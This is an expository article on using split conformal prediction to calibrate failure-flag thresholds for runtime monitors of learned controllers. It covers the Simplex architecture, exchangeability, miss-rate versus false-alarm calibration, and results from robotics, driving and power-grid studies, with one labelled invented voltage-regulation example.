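# Conformal prediction for failure flags on learned controllers

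## Learned controllers, fallbacks and the threshold problem

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that attach an error rate to a predictive model's output without assuming that the data follow a particular probability distribution. In control engineering, it has a fairly narrow use, setting the threshold at which a program monitoring a learned controller raises a *failure flag*. A learned controller is one that acquired its behaviour from data, and a failure flag is a yes-or-no signal, during operation, that the controller is failing or about to fail. When the program raises the flag, a simpler fallback takes over. The flag has a stated error rate, but that rate holds only under conditions that power grids, buildings and other infrastructure do not reliably meet.

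### Controllers without a written operating range

A controller turns measurements into actions. Engineers design many controllers by hand from a model of the physics, and they can use the same model to work out roughly where the design stops working. A *learned controller* is instead trained on data. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and shifts toward those that earn a higher reward. In imitation learning, it copies recorded human behaviour. Both methods typically produce a neural network, a large collection of fitted numbers that don't specify the conditions in which the network works well. People find those conditions mostly by running the controller and observing what happens.

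In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) describes robot controllers that copy human demonstrations, of folding clothes for instance, as sensitive to changes in the lighting, the shape of an object or the wording of an instruction. A designer cannot see whether the present situation lies inside the range of the training data or, if it does, whether there were enough similar examples to support reliable behaviour. So a shift too small for anyone to notice can cause a failure.

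Power systems researchers also look for the range by testing. *PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of five simulated tasks, from bidding by power generators to running the local grid of a data centre. It records both how much reward a learned controller earns and how often it breaks safety limits, and it includes stress conditions that differ from those of training. *Topology-Aware Graph Reinforcement Learning for Energy Storage Systems Optimal Dispatch* (2026) reports that controllers that take the grid's wiring as an input broke voltage limits less often than a plain neural network in most versions of a test grid with 34 connection points, but this advantage was much less clear in two of the versions with a rearranged layout.

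Formal verification is a partial solution. For some neural controllers, a computer can prove that the system never leaves a safe region. The proof rests on assumptions about the dynamics, the sensors and the surroundings. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) points out that the proof no longer guarantees safety when those assumptions fail. Proving safety again while the system runs is usually too slow, so engineers still need to know during operation whether the existing proof applies.

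### The Simplex arrangement

Another approach is to supervise the learned controller instead of trusting it. Lui Sha, who developed the idea, calls this "using simplicity to control complexity" and explains it with a sorting example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008). Suppose a programmer can prove that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot prove it for a fast one. She runs the fast one anyway, inside a guard that lets it reorder the items but not change, add or delete any. A quick check then shows whether the output is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one does the job, so the combined system is provably correct whatever the fast program does.

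Control is harder than sorting because often no one can check whether a command is the right one. Sha instead proposes checking the state that the command would lead to. The system accepts the command only if the simple controller could still stabilise the system from that state. His real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight-control software is new and complex. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747, which have been in service for more than 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the region that the older laws can handle.

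The *Simplex architecture* has three parts: an untrusted high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a *runtime monitor*, a program that observes the system in operation and decides which controller is in charge. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) applies it to neural networks, with implementations for an inverted pendulum and a small rover. Other engineers have used the architecture in flight control and spacecraft, according to the review of earlier work in *GURU* (2026). The simple controller is one kind of *fallback*, which is whatever takes over when the learned controller is not trustworthy. Other fallbacks include a safe stop and a call to a human operator.

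The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the learned controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes unlatched designs, which return control as soon as the danger condition clears, from latched designs, which keep the fallback in charge until the system meets a separate release condition. Unlatched designs can switch rapidly back and forth, which wears out equipment.

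All of this works best when someone can calculate where the danger begins. Hobbs and colleagues use a car heading for a wall. A car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but no amount of braking will save it. Let *d* be the distance to the wall and *v* the speed, in units where the hardest possible braking has strength 1. The car needs a distance of *v*²/2 to stop, so it is safe exactly when

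*v*² ≤ 2*d*.

A monitor can compute *v*² − 2*d* at every moment and brake just before it reaches zero. This threshold follows from the mechanics, so no one needs past crashes to find it.

The advanced controller may operate only within the certified region. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) notes that, in Simplex generally, a cautious estimate of the states from which the backup can recover excludes states that the advanced controller could have used safely. For large systems, calculating the region may be infeasible. Nesti and colleagues could calculate one for the pendulum, but for the rover they used limits they chose themselves, such as limits on speed and distance to obstacles. They left monitoring of the neural network's own behaviour to future work.

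### Where scores come from

When no formula identifies dangerous situations, the monitor has to use a *score*, a number it computes from the current situation that is higher when the situation looks more unusual or risky. Statisticians call this a "nonconformity score". In papers that score safety instead, a higher number means a safer situation. Most scores come from a few sources.

- Distance from training data: the monitor measures how far the current inputs lie from the examples on which the controller trained.
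- Disagreement between models: engineers train several models on the same task and measure how much their outputs differ, on the theory that models agree where the data taught them something and scatter where it did not.
- Predicted safety margin: a model forecasts how close the system will come to a limit, and a smaller margin gives a higher score.

For robots that repeatedly plan a short run of movements, Agia adds a measure of how much each new plan contradicts the previous one.

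These scores measure different things. Ruchkin and colleagues give the example of a camera image of a stop sign that looks unlike anything in the training data. It is unclear how much such an image undermines a guarantee that the car will not collide. Agia makes a similar objection to detectors that check only for unfamiliar inputs, since an unfamiliar scene may not make the robot fail.

Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, compared a disagreement score with four scores based on distance or density. The test used a learned controller that ran generators, batteries, capacitors and an adjustable transformer in a simulated low-voltage grid. Given one familiar and one unfamiliar day, every score ranked the unfamiliar day higher about 97 or 98 times in 100. Among the unfamiliar days, the disagreement score had a rank correlation of 0.61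 with the lost reward (1 would be a perfect ordering and 0 none), while the other four fell between −0.22 and −0.16. For the penalty for breaking operating limits, the correlations were 0.46 for the disagreement score and 0.04 to 0.11 for the others, with a lot of variation between trained models. A failure flag needs to pick out harmful days, which was much harder here than detecting unfamiliar ones.

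### From a score to a flag

Even a good score needs a threshold before it can serve as a flag. If the monitor reports a disagreement of 3.7, an operator can't tell from that number alone whether the fallback should take over, because the score has no natural unit and no equivalent of the car's zero. Zhang found that raw scores were not comparable even between separately trained copies of the same system, so each copy needed its own threshold. An operator who retrains the controller therefore cannot keep the old threshold.

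Choosing a threshold means trading misses against false alarms. A *miss* is a failure that occurs without a flag, and a *false alarm* is a flag when no failure would have occurred. The *miss rate* is the share of failures that go unflagged, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of non-failures that the monitor flags. The two rates have different denominators, which is easy to forget when failures are rare. Raising the threshold never increases false alarms and never reduces misses.

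Which error is worse depends on the machine. Hobbs and colleagues contrast lift doors with the ground-collision system of the F-16 fighter, which takes over from the pilot and pulls the aircraft up. A lift door that fails to detect a person is dangerous, while one that reopens for no reason at worst makes somebody take the stairs. But a fighter pilot cannot have the aircraft taking control unnecessarily in the middle of a mission. One pilot thought that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off, leaving them unprotected. The designers therefore used data to set a threshold. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they reached their limit of comfort. From the results, the designers decided that a recovery does not count as a nuisance if it starts with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

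That is a sensible way to choose a threshold, but it does not give an error rate for the next flight. Researchers on learned systems mostly agree that getting one takes separate work. Ruchkin and colleagues write that detectors without a known probability model need post-hoc calibration before anyone can guarantee their performance. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) keep Simplex as the layer that acts during operation and include calibrating its thresholds among the things testing must provide.

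When Zhang set the threshold to tolerate missing 10% of the harmful calibration cases, the fallback, a conventional optimisation program, took over in 75.8% of test episodes. At a tolerance of 20%, it took over in 61.5%. The controllers and the score were the same in both cases, so changing the threshold alone shifted the fallback's share by 14 percentage points. These shares include both needed and needless handovers, so they are not false alarm rates.

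### An invented example: voltage on a distribution network

This example and its figures are invented. A utility runs a distribution network, which carries electricity from a substation to homes and businesses. Voltage must stay between 0.95 and 1.05 times its nominal value, the same limits that Zhang used for one of the test grids. Heavy demand lowers voltage along the line and rooftop solar panels raise it, so the utility uses *voltage regulators*, transformers whose output can be stepped up or down. A learned controller chooses the steps. The fallback is a rule-based controller, which moves a regulator one step whenever the local voltage has been too high or too low for a set time. It wastes some energy, but the utility's engineers have known its behaviour for years. Learned controllers are not yet as well established. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based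 Voltage Regulation* (2026) lists limited reliability among the reasons such methods see restricted use in safety-critical power systems.

Each day is one *episode*, a complete run that counts as a single case. A monitor gives each day one score, early enough for the rule-based controller to take over before the voltage leaves its limits. A failure is a day on which the voltage *would* leave its limits if the learned controller stayed in charge. The definition is conditional because, on a day when the fallback takes over, nobody directly observes whether the learned controller would have failed. Failures happen on one day in 100.

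Over 1,000 days, the utility should expect about 10 failures and 990 days without one. A monitor that never raises a flag would be right on 99% of days but would catch no failures. Suppose one threshold flags 9 of the 10 failures and 99 of the other days. The miss rate and the false alarm rate are both 10%, but only 9 of the 108 flags are correct. A higher threshold might flag 6 of the failures and 10 of the other days. Operators would then see 16 flags instead of 108, but the monitor would miss four failures instead of one. No threshold works well if the score predicts failures poorly. If the score were pure noise, catching 90% of failures would mean flagging about 90% of all days.

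The utility does not have those 1,000 days in advance. A year of records holds three or four failures. An engineer could set the threshold just below the lowest score among them, and it would have caught every failure last year. But the engineer can't tell from that record what share it will catch next year, because the threshold was chosen to fit those very days. With conformal prediction, the engineer instead uses a fixed rule to compute the threshold from the scores of past days. A theorem then bounds the probability of error on a new day, provided that the new day is, in a precise sense, interchangeable with the past ones.

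## Exchangeability and the split conformal threshold

This kind of interchangeability is called *exchangeability*. A sequence of random quantities is exchangeable if every reordering has the same joint probability distribution. For example, if the scores on three days are exchangeable, the order 2, 5, 9 is as probable as 9, 2, 5 or any of the other four orders, and the same holds for any other three values. Conformal prediction requires the past cases and the new case to be exchangeable together, not just the past cases among themselves.

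### Which sequences are exchangeable

Most work in machine learning makes an assumption stronger than exchangeability, that the cases are *independent and identically distributed*. This means that each case is drawn from the same fixed distribution and no draw affects another. Every such sequence is exchangeable, but the reverse does not hold, because the members of an exchangeable sequence share a distribution but may depend on each other (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*).

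Balls drawn without replacement from an urn of three red and two blue are exchangeable but not independent. They are exchangeable because reordering a sequence of colors doesn't change its probability. For example, red, red, blue has probability 3/5 × 2/4 × 2/3 = 1/5, and blue, red, red has probability 2/5 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/5. They are not independent because after one red ball is drawn, the chance of drawing another falls from 3/5 to 1/2.

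Dependence can also work in the other direction. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a region has a calm year or a stormy one, and the days of that year are then independent draws. A storm on Monday is evidence of a stormy year, so it raises the probability of a storm on Tuesday, yet every order of the days is still equally probable. By de Finetti's theorem, every infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of this kind. Vovk (2025), in *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction*, concludes that the two assumptions are effectively equivalent for infinite sequences but can differ greatly for finite ones. For example, a random shuffle of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 is exchangeable, but 1,000 independent draws from those numbers would almost certainly repeat some and leave out others.

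Engineers who work with time series more often assume *stationarity*, which means that the joint distribution of a window of readings stays the same when the window shifts in time. Reordering the readings within the window can still change that distribution. Suppose, as a simplification, that electricity demand is read twice a day and is always low at night and high in the evening. If the record always starts at night, the first reading is always low and the second always high, so the readings do not even share a distribution. If a coin toss picks the starting point, the record is equally likely to run low, high, low, high or high, low, high, low. That process is stationary but not exchangeable, because the order low, low, high, high never occurs.

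A random walk, in which each value equals the previous one plus an independent random step, has neither property. The steps are exchangeable but the values are not, because their standard deviation grows over time and is ten times as large after 100 steps as after one. The error of a slowly drifting sensor behaves roughly like this.

For the utility in the voltage example, a whole day is one case, which accounts for the daily cycle but not the seasons. If the utility drew 200 of last year's 365 days at random, as in the urn example, those days would be exchangeable in the order drawn. This would be true however strong the seasons were and however closely each day resembled the one before, because the draw is random. An engineer could calibrate on the first 199 days and test on the last, and the guarantee would hold, but only for days drawn from last year.

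In practice the utility calibrates on last year's days and uses the threshold on this year's. If households installed solar panels over the winter, this year's days come from a different distribution. Even without a trend, tomorrow will probably resemble today more than it resembles a random day from last year. Shuffling the calibration days does not help, because the new day is not part of the shuffle. This also makes some back-tests misleading. If an engineer pools both years and splits them at random into calibration and test days, the error rate will be about right even if the method would have failed in calendar order.

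The objection that probabilities can change over time is three centuries older than conformal prediction. Vovk cites Leibniz, who wrote to Jacob Bernoulli that probabilities do not stay constant because their causes do not. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make the same point about finance, where new laws or major world events can drastically change market behaviour.

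### The rule

*Split conformal prediction* is the version of the method that engineers use most. For a failure flag it works as follows.

1. Train the controller, and any model that the score needs, on one set of data.
2. Set aside *n* other cases that played no part in the training. These are the *calibration set*.
3. Compute the score of each calibration case.
4. Choose a tolerated error rate α, such as 0.05, and compute *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The threshold *q* is the *k*-th smallest calibration score.
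5. During operation, raise the flag whenever the new score is above *q*.

*Coverage* is the probability that the new score is at or below *q*. The term comes from prediction, the method's original purpose. In prediction, the score measures how badly a possible outcome fits the model's forecast, and the method returns all outcomes whose score is at most *q*. Suppose a model forecasts the lowest voltage of the day, the score is the size of the forecast error, and calibration gives *q* = 0.008. For a forecast of 0.962, the method returns the range from 0.954 to 0.970. The true voltage lies in that range exactly when its score is at most 0.008, so the range and the score have the same coverage.

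The calibration cases must be separate from the training data. A model usually fits its training examples better than new ones, so calibrating on them would make the scores too low, and the threshold with them. Using the calibration set to choose between models is a subtler mistake. In an exercise by Angelopoulos and colleagues, an engineer keeps whichever of two forecasting models made smaller errors on the calibration set, then calibrates on the same cases. The guarantee no longer holds, because the choice favours the model that happened to do well on those cases. Trying ten scores for a failure flag and keeping the one with the most attractive threshold is the same mistake. Making the choice on other data before calibrating avoids it.

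### Why it works

We write *S*₁, …, *S*ₙ for the calibration scores and *S*ₙ₊₁ for the new score. We first assume that no two scores are equal and that *k* is at most *n*.

The scores are exchangeable if the cases are, because the scoring formula was fixed before anyone looked at these cases and is the same for every case. Reordering the cases therefore only reorders the scores.

Sorting all *n* + 1 scores from smallest to largest gives each case a distinct rank from 1 to *n* + 1. By exchangeability, all the cases are equally likely to have any given rank. The new case therefore has each rank with probability 1/(*n* + 1), and its rank is at most *k* with probability *k*/(*n* + 1). *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) illustrates this with a bag containing the *n* + 1 values without their labels. Someone who sees the values has no reason to think that any one of them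 is more likely than another to be the new one.

The threshold uses only the *n* calibration scores, so one more step is necessary. If the new score has rank *k* or lower, at most *k* − 1 calibration scores are below it, and so the *k*-th smallest calibration score is above it. If its rank is higher than *k*, at least *k* calibration scores are below it, and so the *k*-th smallest is too. The new score is thus at or below *q* exactly when its rank is at most *k*, which gives

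P(*S*ₙ₊₁ ≤ *q*) = *k*/(*n* + 1).

Because *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, it is at least that number and less than one above it. Dividing by *n* + 1 gives both bounds:

1 − α ≤ P(*S*ₙ₊₁ ≤ *q*) < 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1).

The rule raises a flag with probability at most α, and this probability is not far below α. It is an average over both possible calibration sets and new cases, so the probability for a particular calibration set can be higher or lower.

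The lower bound still holds when scores tie. If ties are broken at random, the argument above still applies, and because the rule does not flag a score equal to *q*, leaving ties unbroken can only increase coverage. But the upper bound can fail. If a score is the same every day, it always equals the threshold, so the flag is never raised and coverage is 100%. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that coverage exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(*n* + 1) plus the probability that the new score ties with a calibration score. This matters for coarse scores, such as a count of sensors outside their normal range.

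The proof also shows how a random walk breaks the guarantee. With a tolerance of 5% and 19 successive values from a walk with Gaussian steps, the rule sets the threshold at the largest value. If the values were exchangeable, the next one would exceed the threshold with probability 1/20. For the walk, the probability is about 12.9%, because the latest value is more likely than a middle one to be the largest.

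### The threshold for the voltage flag

Suppose the utility ran the learned controller for a trial year without a flag. Its engineers set aside 199 days when the voltage stayed within limits and did not use them in training. With α = 0.05, *k* = ⌈200 × 0.95⌉ = 190, so the threshold is the 190th smallest score, and nine of the 199 days are above it. If all scores differ, coverage is exactly 190/200, or 95%. The calibration set contains only days when the voltage stayed within limits, so the result applies to a new day when it also does. Such a day has a 5% probability of being flagged.

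Nine out of 199 is about 4.5%, slightly stricter than the target. The *n* + 1 in the formula causes this, and it matters most when the calibration set is small. A simpler version without it takes the ⌈*n*(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score, and Gibbs and Candès give its exact coverage as ⌈*n*(1 − α)⌉/(*n* + 1). With 20 calibration cases and a 5% tolerance, the simpler version uses the 19th smallest score and covers 19/21, or 90.5%, so the flag goes up nearly twice as often as intended. The corrected rule uses the 20th and covers 95.2%. With 1,000 cases the simpler version covers 94.9%, so the correction hardly matters.

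The same calculation gives the operator a number that is easier to read than a raw score. The *conformal p-value* of a new day is

*p* = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one)/(*n* + 1).

If the monitor shows a disagreement of 3.7 and four of the 199 good days scored at least that high, then *p* = (4 + 1)/(199 + 1), or 2.5%. Flagging whenever *p* is at most α gives the same flags as the threshold. Because *p* has the same scale for every score, it also deals with Zhang's problem of trained copies whose raw scores were not comparable, provided that each copy has its own calibration scores. Among good days exchangeable with the calibration set, a *p* of 2.5% or lower occurs at most 2.5% of the time, but *p* is not the probability that a given day is good.

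The smallest possible *p* is 1/(*n* + 1), which occurs when the new score is higher than all the others. Vovk calls this the "fundamental limitation of conformal prediction", and it sets a minimum size for the calibration set. With 19 calibration cases and α = 0.05, *k* is 19 and the threshold is the largest score. With 18, *k* = ⌈19 × 0.95⌉ = ⌈18.05⌉ = 19, but there are only 18 scores to choose from. If the new case is exchangeable with those 18, it has a 1 in 19 chance (5.3%) of having the highest score, so even a monitor that raised the flag only for new highs would raise it too often. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) adds infinity to the list of calibration scores before picking the *k*-th smallest. With 18 cases the threshold is then infinite, so the monitor meets the guarantee but never flags a failure.

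For a tolerance of α, the rule needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration cases to give a finite threshold, whatever the score. That means 9 cases for a tolerance of 10%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. A utility that wanted a false alarm on only one good day in 1,000 would need nearly three years of good days for calibration.

### Origins, and the full version

Vovk traces the method to discussions in the summer of 1996 with Alex Gammerman and Vladimir Vapnik, his colleagues at Royal Holloway, University of London. Their first paper on it, *Learning by Transduction* (1998), attached a confidence to each prediction of a support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary depends on only a few of the training examples. They tested it on distinguishing handwritten 2s from 7s, with 800 training examples and 100 test examples. Choosing the label with the highest confidence led to five errors, compared with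 one for the ordinary machine, so they kept the machine's predictions and used their method only to supply the confidence. Scores in that version could only be 0 or 1; the general method followed in 1999. Both were forms of *full conformal prediction*, which adds the new case to the training data with a guessed outcome, retrains the model, checks whether the new case's score is unusual compared with the others, and repeats this for every possible outcome. It uses all the data for both training and calibration, which tends to give narrower ranges, but the retraining is usually impractical for a neural network. Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced the split version in 2002, which trains the model only once but requires holding some data back for calibration.

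### What "distribution-free" means

People often call conformal prediction *distribution-free* because the proof assumes no particular distribution for the scores. Suppose an engineer instead sets the threshold at the average score plus 1.645 standard deviations. This flags 5% of good days if the scores follow a bell curve, but 7.1% if they follow an exponential distribution, which has a longer upper tail. The conformal threshold keeps the rate at or below 5% in both cases. The theorem also doesn't require an accurate model or a large calibration set, beyond the minimum size needed for a finite threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues contrast this with most nonparametric statistics, which also avoids specific formulas but commonly assumes, for example, that the distribution is smooth.

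The calibration cases and the new case can come from any distribution, but they must share it, and their order must carry no information. For a system that operates over time, this exchangeability assumption is often the least plausible part of the argument. Inspecting the calibration set cannot confirm that it holds, because although a trend in the scores would be evidence against exchangeability, the absence of a trend is little evidence that the new case will be exchangeable with the calibration cases.

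The guarantee also holds regardless of the quality of the score. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the example of a score that is pure noise. The method then returns a random selection of outcomes, large enough to contain the true one at the stated rate. With a poor voltage forecast, the calibrated error might be 0.05 instead of 0.008. The range around 0.962 would then run from 0.912 to 1.012, which has the promised coverage but is too wide to show whether the voltage will fall below its limit of 0.95.

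The effect of a poor score is harder to see with a failure flag, because the output is only a yes or a no. A score made of random noise, calibrated on the 199 good days, would flag 5% of good days, as guaranteed, but it would also miss 95% of failures.

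## Which error the guarantee bounds: missed failures or false alarms

Suppose the utility calibrates the same noise score on days when the voltage left its limits, instead of on good days. The flag then misses only 5% of failures, but it also goes up on 95% of good days. With the same score and theorem, calibrating on failures rather than successes bounds the miss rate instead of the false alarm rate.

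To calibrate on *m* past failures with a tolerated miss rate ε, an engineer reverses the rule and computes *k* = ⌊ε(*m* + 1)⌋, now rounding down. The threshold is the *k*-th smallest failure score, and the monitor flags every case that scores at or above it. A new failure is equally likely to have any rank among the *m* + 1 failures, so it falls below the threshold and is missed with probability *k*/(*m* + 1), which is at most ε.

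This gives an error rate for the engineer's threshold, the lowest failure score of the past year. With four failures on record, *k* = 1 and the miss rate is 1/5, or 20%. A miss rate of 5% requires 19 failures, which would take more than five years to record at one failure every 100 days. With fewer than 19, *k* is 0 and the monitor can meet the 5% rate only by flagging every day. A shortage of successes has the opposite effect: a monitor calibrated on too few of them never flags.

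### A warning system with a bounded miss rate

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, worked out the failure-calibrated version for robotics. Their running example is a system that warns a driver before another car gets too close. A prediction model supplies a forecast *Y* of where the cars are going, while *Z* is where they really end up if nobody issues a warning. A safety score *f*(*Z*), such as the distance to the nearest car, defines danger: the situation is unsafe if *f*(*Z*) is below a chosen limit *f*₀. Nobody knows *Z* in advance, so the system has to decide from a surrogate score *g*(*Y*), such as the predicted distance. Low scores mean danger here. A warning rule *w*, which equals 1 when it issues a warning, is *ε-safe* if

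P(*w*(*Y*) = 1 | *f*(*Z*) < *f*₀) ≥ 1 − ε.

The probability in the definition of ε-safety is over unsafe situations only, so the definition does not limit false alarms. A system that always warns is ε-safe for every ε. The aim is therefore to achieve ε-safety with as few false alarms as possible.

1. List the surrogate scores of all past unsafe situations. Call the list *A* and its length |*A*|.
2. Count the scores in *A* that are lower than the new situation's score. If some are equal to it, add a random whole number between 0 and the number of ties.
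3. Add 1 and divide by |*A*| + 1. The result is *q*.
4. Issue a warning if *q* ≤ 1 − ε.

The system thus stays silent only when the new situation looks safer than nearly all the past unsafe ones.

If the new situation is in fact unsafe, exchangeability makes the numerator of *q* equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to |*A*| + 1. The system misses the danger when the numerator is above (1 − ε)(|*A*| + 1). At most ε(|*A*| + 1) + 1 of the possible values are that high, so the probability of a miss is at most

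ε + 1/(1 + |*A*|).

The extra term appears because this algorithm rounds toward fewer warnings, while the rule above rounds toward more. An engineer can cancel it by setting ε to the desired miss rate minus 1/(1 + |*A*|). Luo and colleagues suggest about 30 unsafe examples for a miss rate of 5%. After the correction, that system warns unless a situation looks safer than all 30, so its real miss rate is 1/31, or 3.2%.

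They contrast this with the usual way to certify a fixed threshold, which is to measure its miss rate on test failures and add a margin for chance. With their margin, certifying a miss rate of at most 5% at 95% confidence takes about 600 failures. This comparison somewhat overstates the conformal method's advantage. A threshold with a true miss rate above 5% would catch 59 failures in a row less than 5% of the time, so 59 failures without a miss are enough. That is still about three times the conformal minimum of 19, but the guarantee is stronger, because the conformal method bounds the miss rate only on average over calibration sets.

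Could a cleverer rule help a utility that has only four failures? A second theorem in the paper, Proposition 2, makes this unlikely. It covers rules that look only at how the new score ranks among *T* past unsafe scores and that guarantee a miss rate of ε for every distribution. Any such rule has a false alarm rate of at least

1 − (1 + *T*)ε.

A rule that sometimes gives no warning must give none for at least one rank. A new unsafe situation has that rank with probability 1/(*T* + 1), so the rule misses at least that often. Only a random override that issues a warning with probability 1 − γ, whatever the score, can lower this rate. The override cuts the minimum miss rate to γ/(*T* + 1), but it also sets off warnings in at least a share 1 − γ of safe situations. Keeping the minimum miss rate at or below ε requires γ ≤ (*T* + 1)ε, so the false alarm rate is at least 1 − (*T* + 1)ε.

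Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 5% with only four failures in the calibration data means raising false alarms on at least 75% of failure-free days. With nine failures, the minimum is 50%. With 19 or more, it is zero, and the false alarm rate depends on the score. With fewer than 19, even a perfect score can't bring false alarms below the minimum, because the guarantee has to hold for bad scores too. Luo and colleagues conjecture that the same limit applies to all distribution-free rules.

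### Tests with good, poor and random scores

The driver alert was tested on two collections of recorded traffic: nuScenes, from Boston and Singapore, and a larger one from the ride-hailing company Lyft. An existing prediction model supplied the forecasts. The safety score was a distance in which vehicles along the car's direction of travel counted as closer than those to the side. Because the trajectories within a scene depend on each other, the test used only one from each scene. Calibration used 50 to 70 unsafe examples for nuScenes and about 50 for Lyft. Over 100 random splits, the average miss rate stayed within the bound, and on nuScenes the false alarm rate was well below 1%.

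These figures are excellent, but the test conditions were favorable. Like the utility's pooled back-test, the test used random splits, so it did not check whether the bound would hold on later traffic. Unsafe situations were also common. The nuScenes calibration split had 105 scenes, so at least about half of them counted as unsafe.

A difference in failure rate between calibration and operation would not by itself break the miss bound, because the algorithm ignores safe cases. Luo and colleagues checked this by deleting safe examples and found no qualitative change in performance. A utility could therefore look for failures, for example by simulating difficult days, provided that the failures it finds resemble those that would occur in operation.

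Robotic grasping was harder. The score came from a neural network that uses an object's shape and a proposed grip to estimate the probability that a two-fingered gripper will pick up and transport the object. The test used synthetic objects and counted a failed pick as unsafe. At a tolerance of 5%, the system missed 5% of failed picks and raised false alarms on 11% of successful ones. At 10%, it missed 10% and the false alarm rate fell to 4%.

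They then deliberately degraded the score by mixing in random noise. As the noise increased, the miss rate stayed within its bound while false alarms became more frequent. With a score of pure noise, the miss bound still held, and the false alarm rate was between 90% and 95%, depending on the tolerance.

Strict targets for missed failures can cause many false alarms even with a very good score. Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, tested two public image detectors with the rounding-down rule, calibrating only on images that contained fire or smoke. At a conventional threshold of 0.5, one detector missed 17.3% of such images and the other 8.4%. The calibrated thresholds met their targets on average for both. With a target miss rate of 5%, the detectors raised false alarms on 1.2% to 3.0% of harmless images, but with a target of 1%, they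 did so on 6.7% to 21.9%. The detectors found nothing in some of the hardest images, such as a tiny fire on the horizon, and gave them a score of zero, so the threshold had to drop almost to zero to catch nearly all the rest.

### Failures that a person has to recognise

The driver alert needs a formula for danger, but sometimes nobody can write one, such as when the danger is a surgical robot handling tissue too roughly. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) instead has a person watch the robot's runs and stop any that look unsafe. The state in which the person stops a run is called an *error state*. A new state's score is its distance to the nearest recorded error state, so here too a low score means danger.

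The threshold is the *k*-th smallest of the distances from each of the *N* error states to its nearest neighbour among the others, where *k* = ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − ε)⌉. The monitor flags any state within that distance of a recorded error state. With ordinary distance, the flagged region is a set of overlapping balls, one around each error state. This region contains a new error state with probability at least 1 − ε.

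The same error states can supply both the score and the threshold, so the method doesn't have to hold back part of a small collection of failures. This works because the method is a shortcut for full conformal prediction, which would recompute every nearest-neighbour distance with the new state included. Adding a state can shorten these distances but never lengthen them, so the distances computed without it are at least as long, and the region is at least as large, as under the full method.

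The guarantee also covers whole runs. If the monitor stays silent throughout a run that ends in an error state, it was silent at the error state itself, and the probability of that is at most ε. However, a flag raised only at the error state still counts as a success. How much notice the fallback gets depends on how early the person stopped the runs. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) counts a failure as missed unless the warning comes a set time before the aircraft becomes unsafe. The pilot can watch a conformal p-value and abort when it gets too high. The usual meaning of the p-value is reversed because the monitor is calibrated on failures, so a high value means the present situation resembles past failures.

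Feldman and colleagues simulated a small drone that collided with obstacles unknown to its controller in 52% of runs. When they calibrated the monitor on 25 collisions, the average rate of unflagged collisions over 20 repetitions stayed within the bound. Subtracting the distance to the nearest safe state from the monitor's score reduced false alarms. In another test, a camera-guided drone had to fly through a gate. One of the researchers watched 200 simulated flights and stopped 45. Calibrated on 30 of the stopped flights, the monitor again kept its average miss rate below the tolerance.

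The miss rate can exceed the tolerance when test flights include a kind of failure that the calibration set doesn't contain. When all the calibration flights started in one half of the room, the monitor had data only on the pillars there. Its miss rate rose far above the 5% tolerance as more test flights started in the other half. When a quarter of the calibration flights started in that other half, the miss rate stayed near 5%.

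### Why many robot monitors calibrate on successes

Many robotics researchers conclude that they should not rely on failure data. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives the reasons and proposes a method called FAIL-Detect. Failures are too varied to list. On the simple task of putting a square piece on a peg, one trained controller let the piece slip early, let it slip late, left it tilted in several ways or did not pick it up. Collecting a representative set of failures is slow and expensive, and in many settings infeasible. Some failures damage equipment or endanger people, so researchers cannot cause them on purpose. A detector trained on known failures may also not recognise a new one. Successful runs, by contrast, accumulate whenever a working controller operates.

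FAIL-Detect sets a 5% tolerance for flagging successful runs by mistake, but it has no corresponding bound for missed failures. It learns from successful examples to compute a score that rises as the robot's observations or planned movements depart from those examples. A separate set of successful runs determines the flagging threshold, which varies over the course of a run.

The best scores reached an average *balanced accuracy* of about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. If the false alarm rate had been exactly 5%, a balanced accuracy of 76% would mean that 43% of failures went unflagged.

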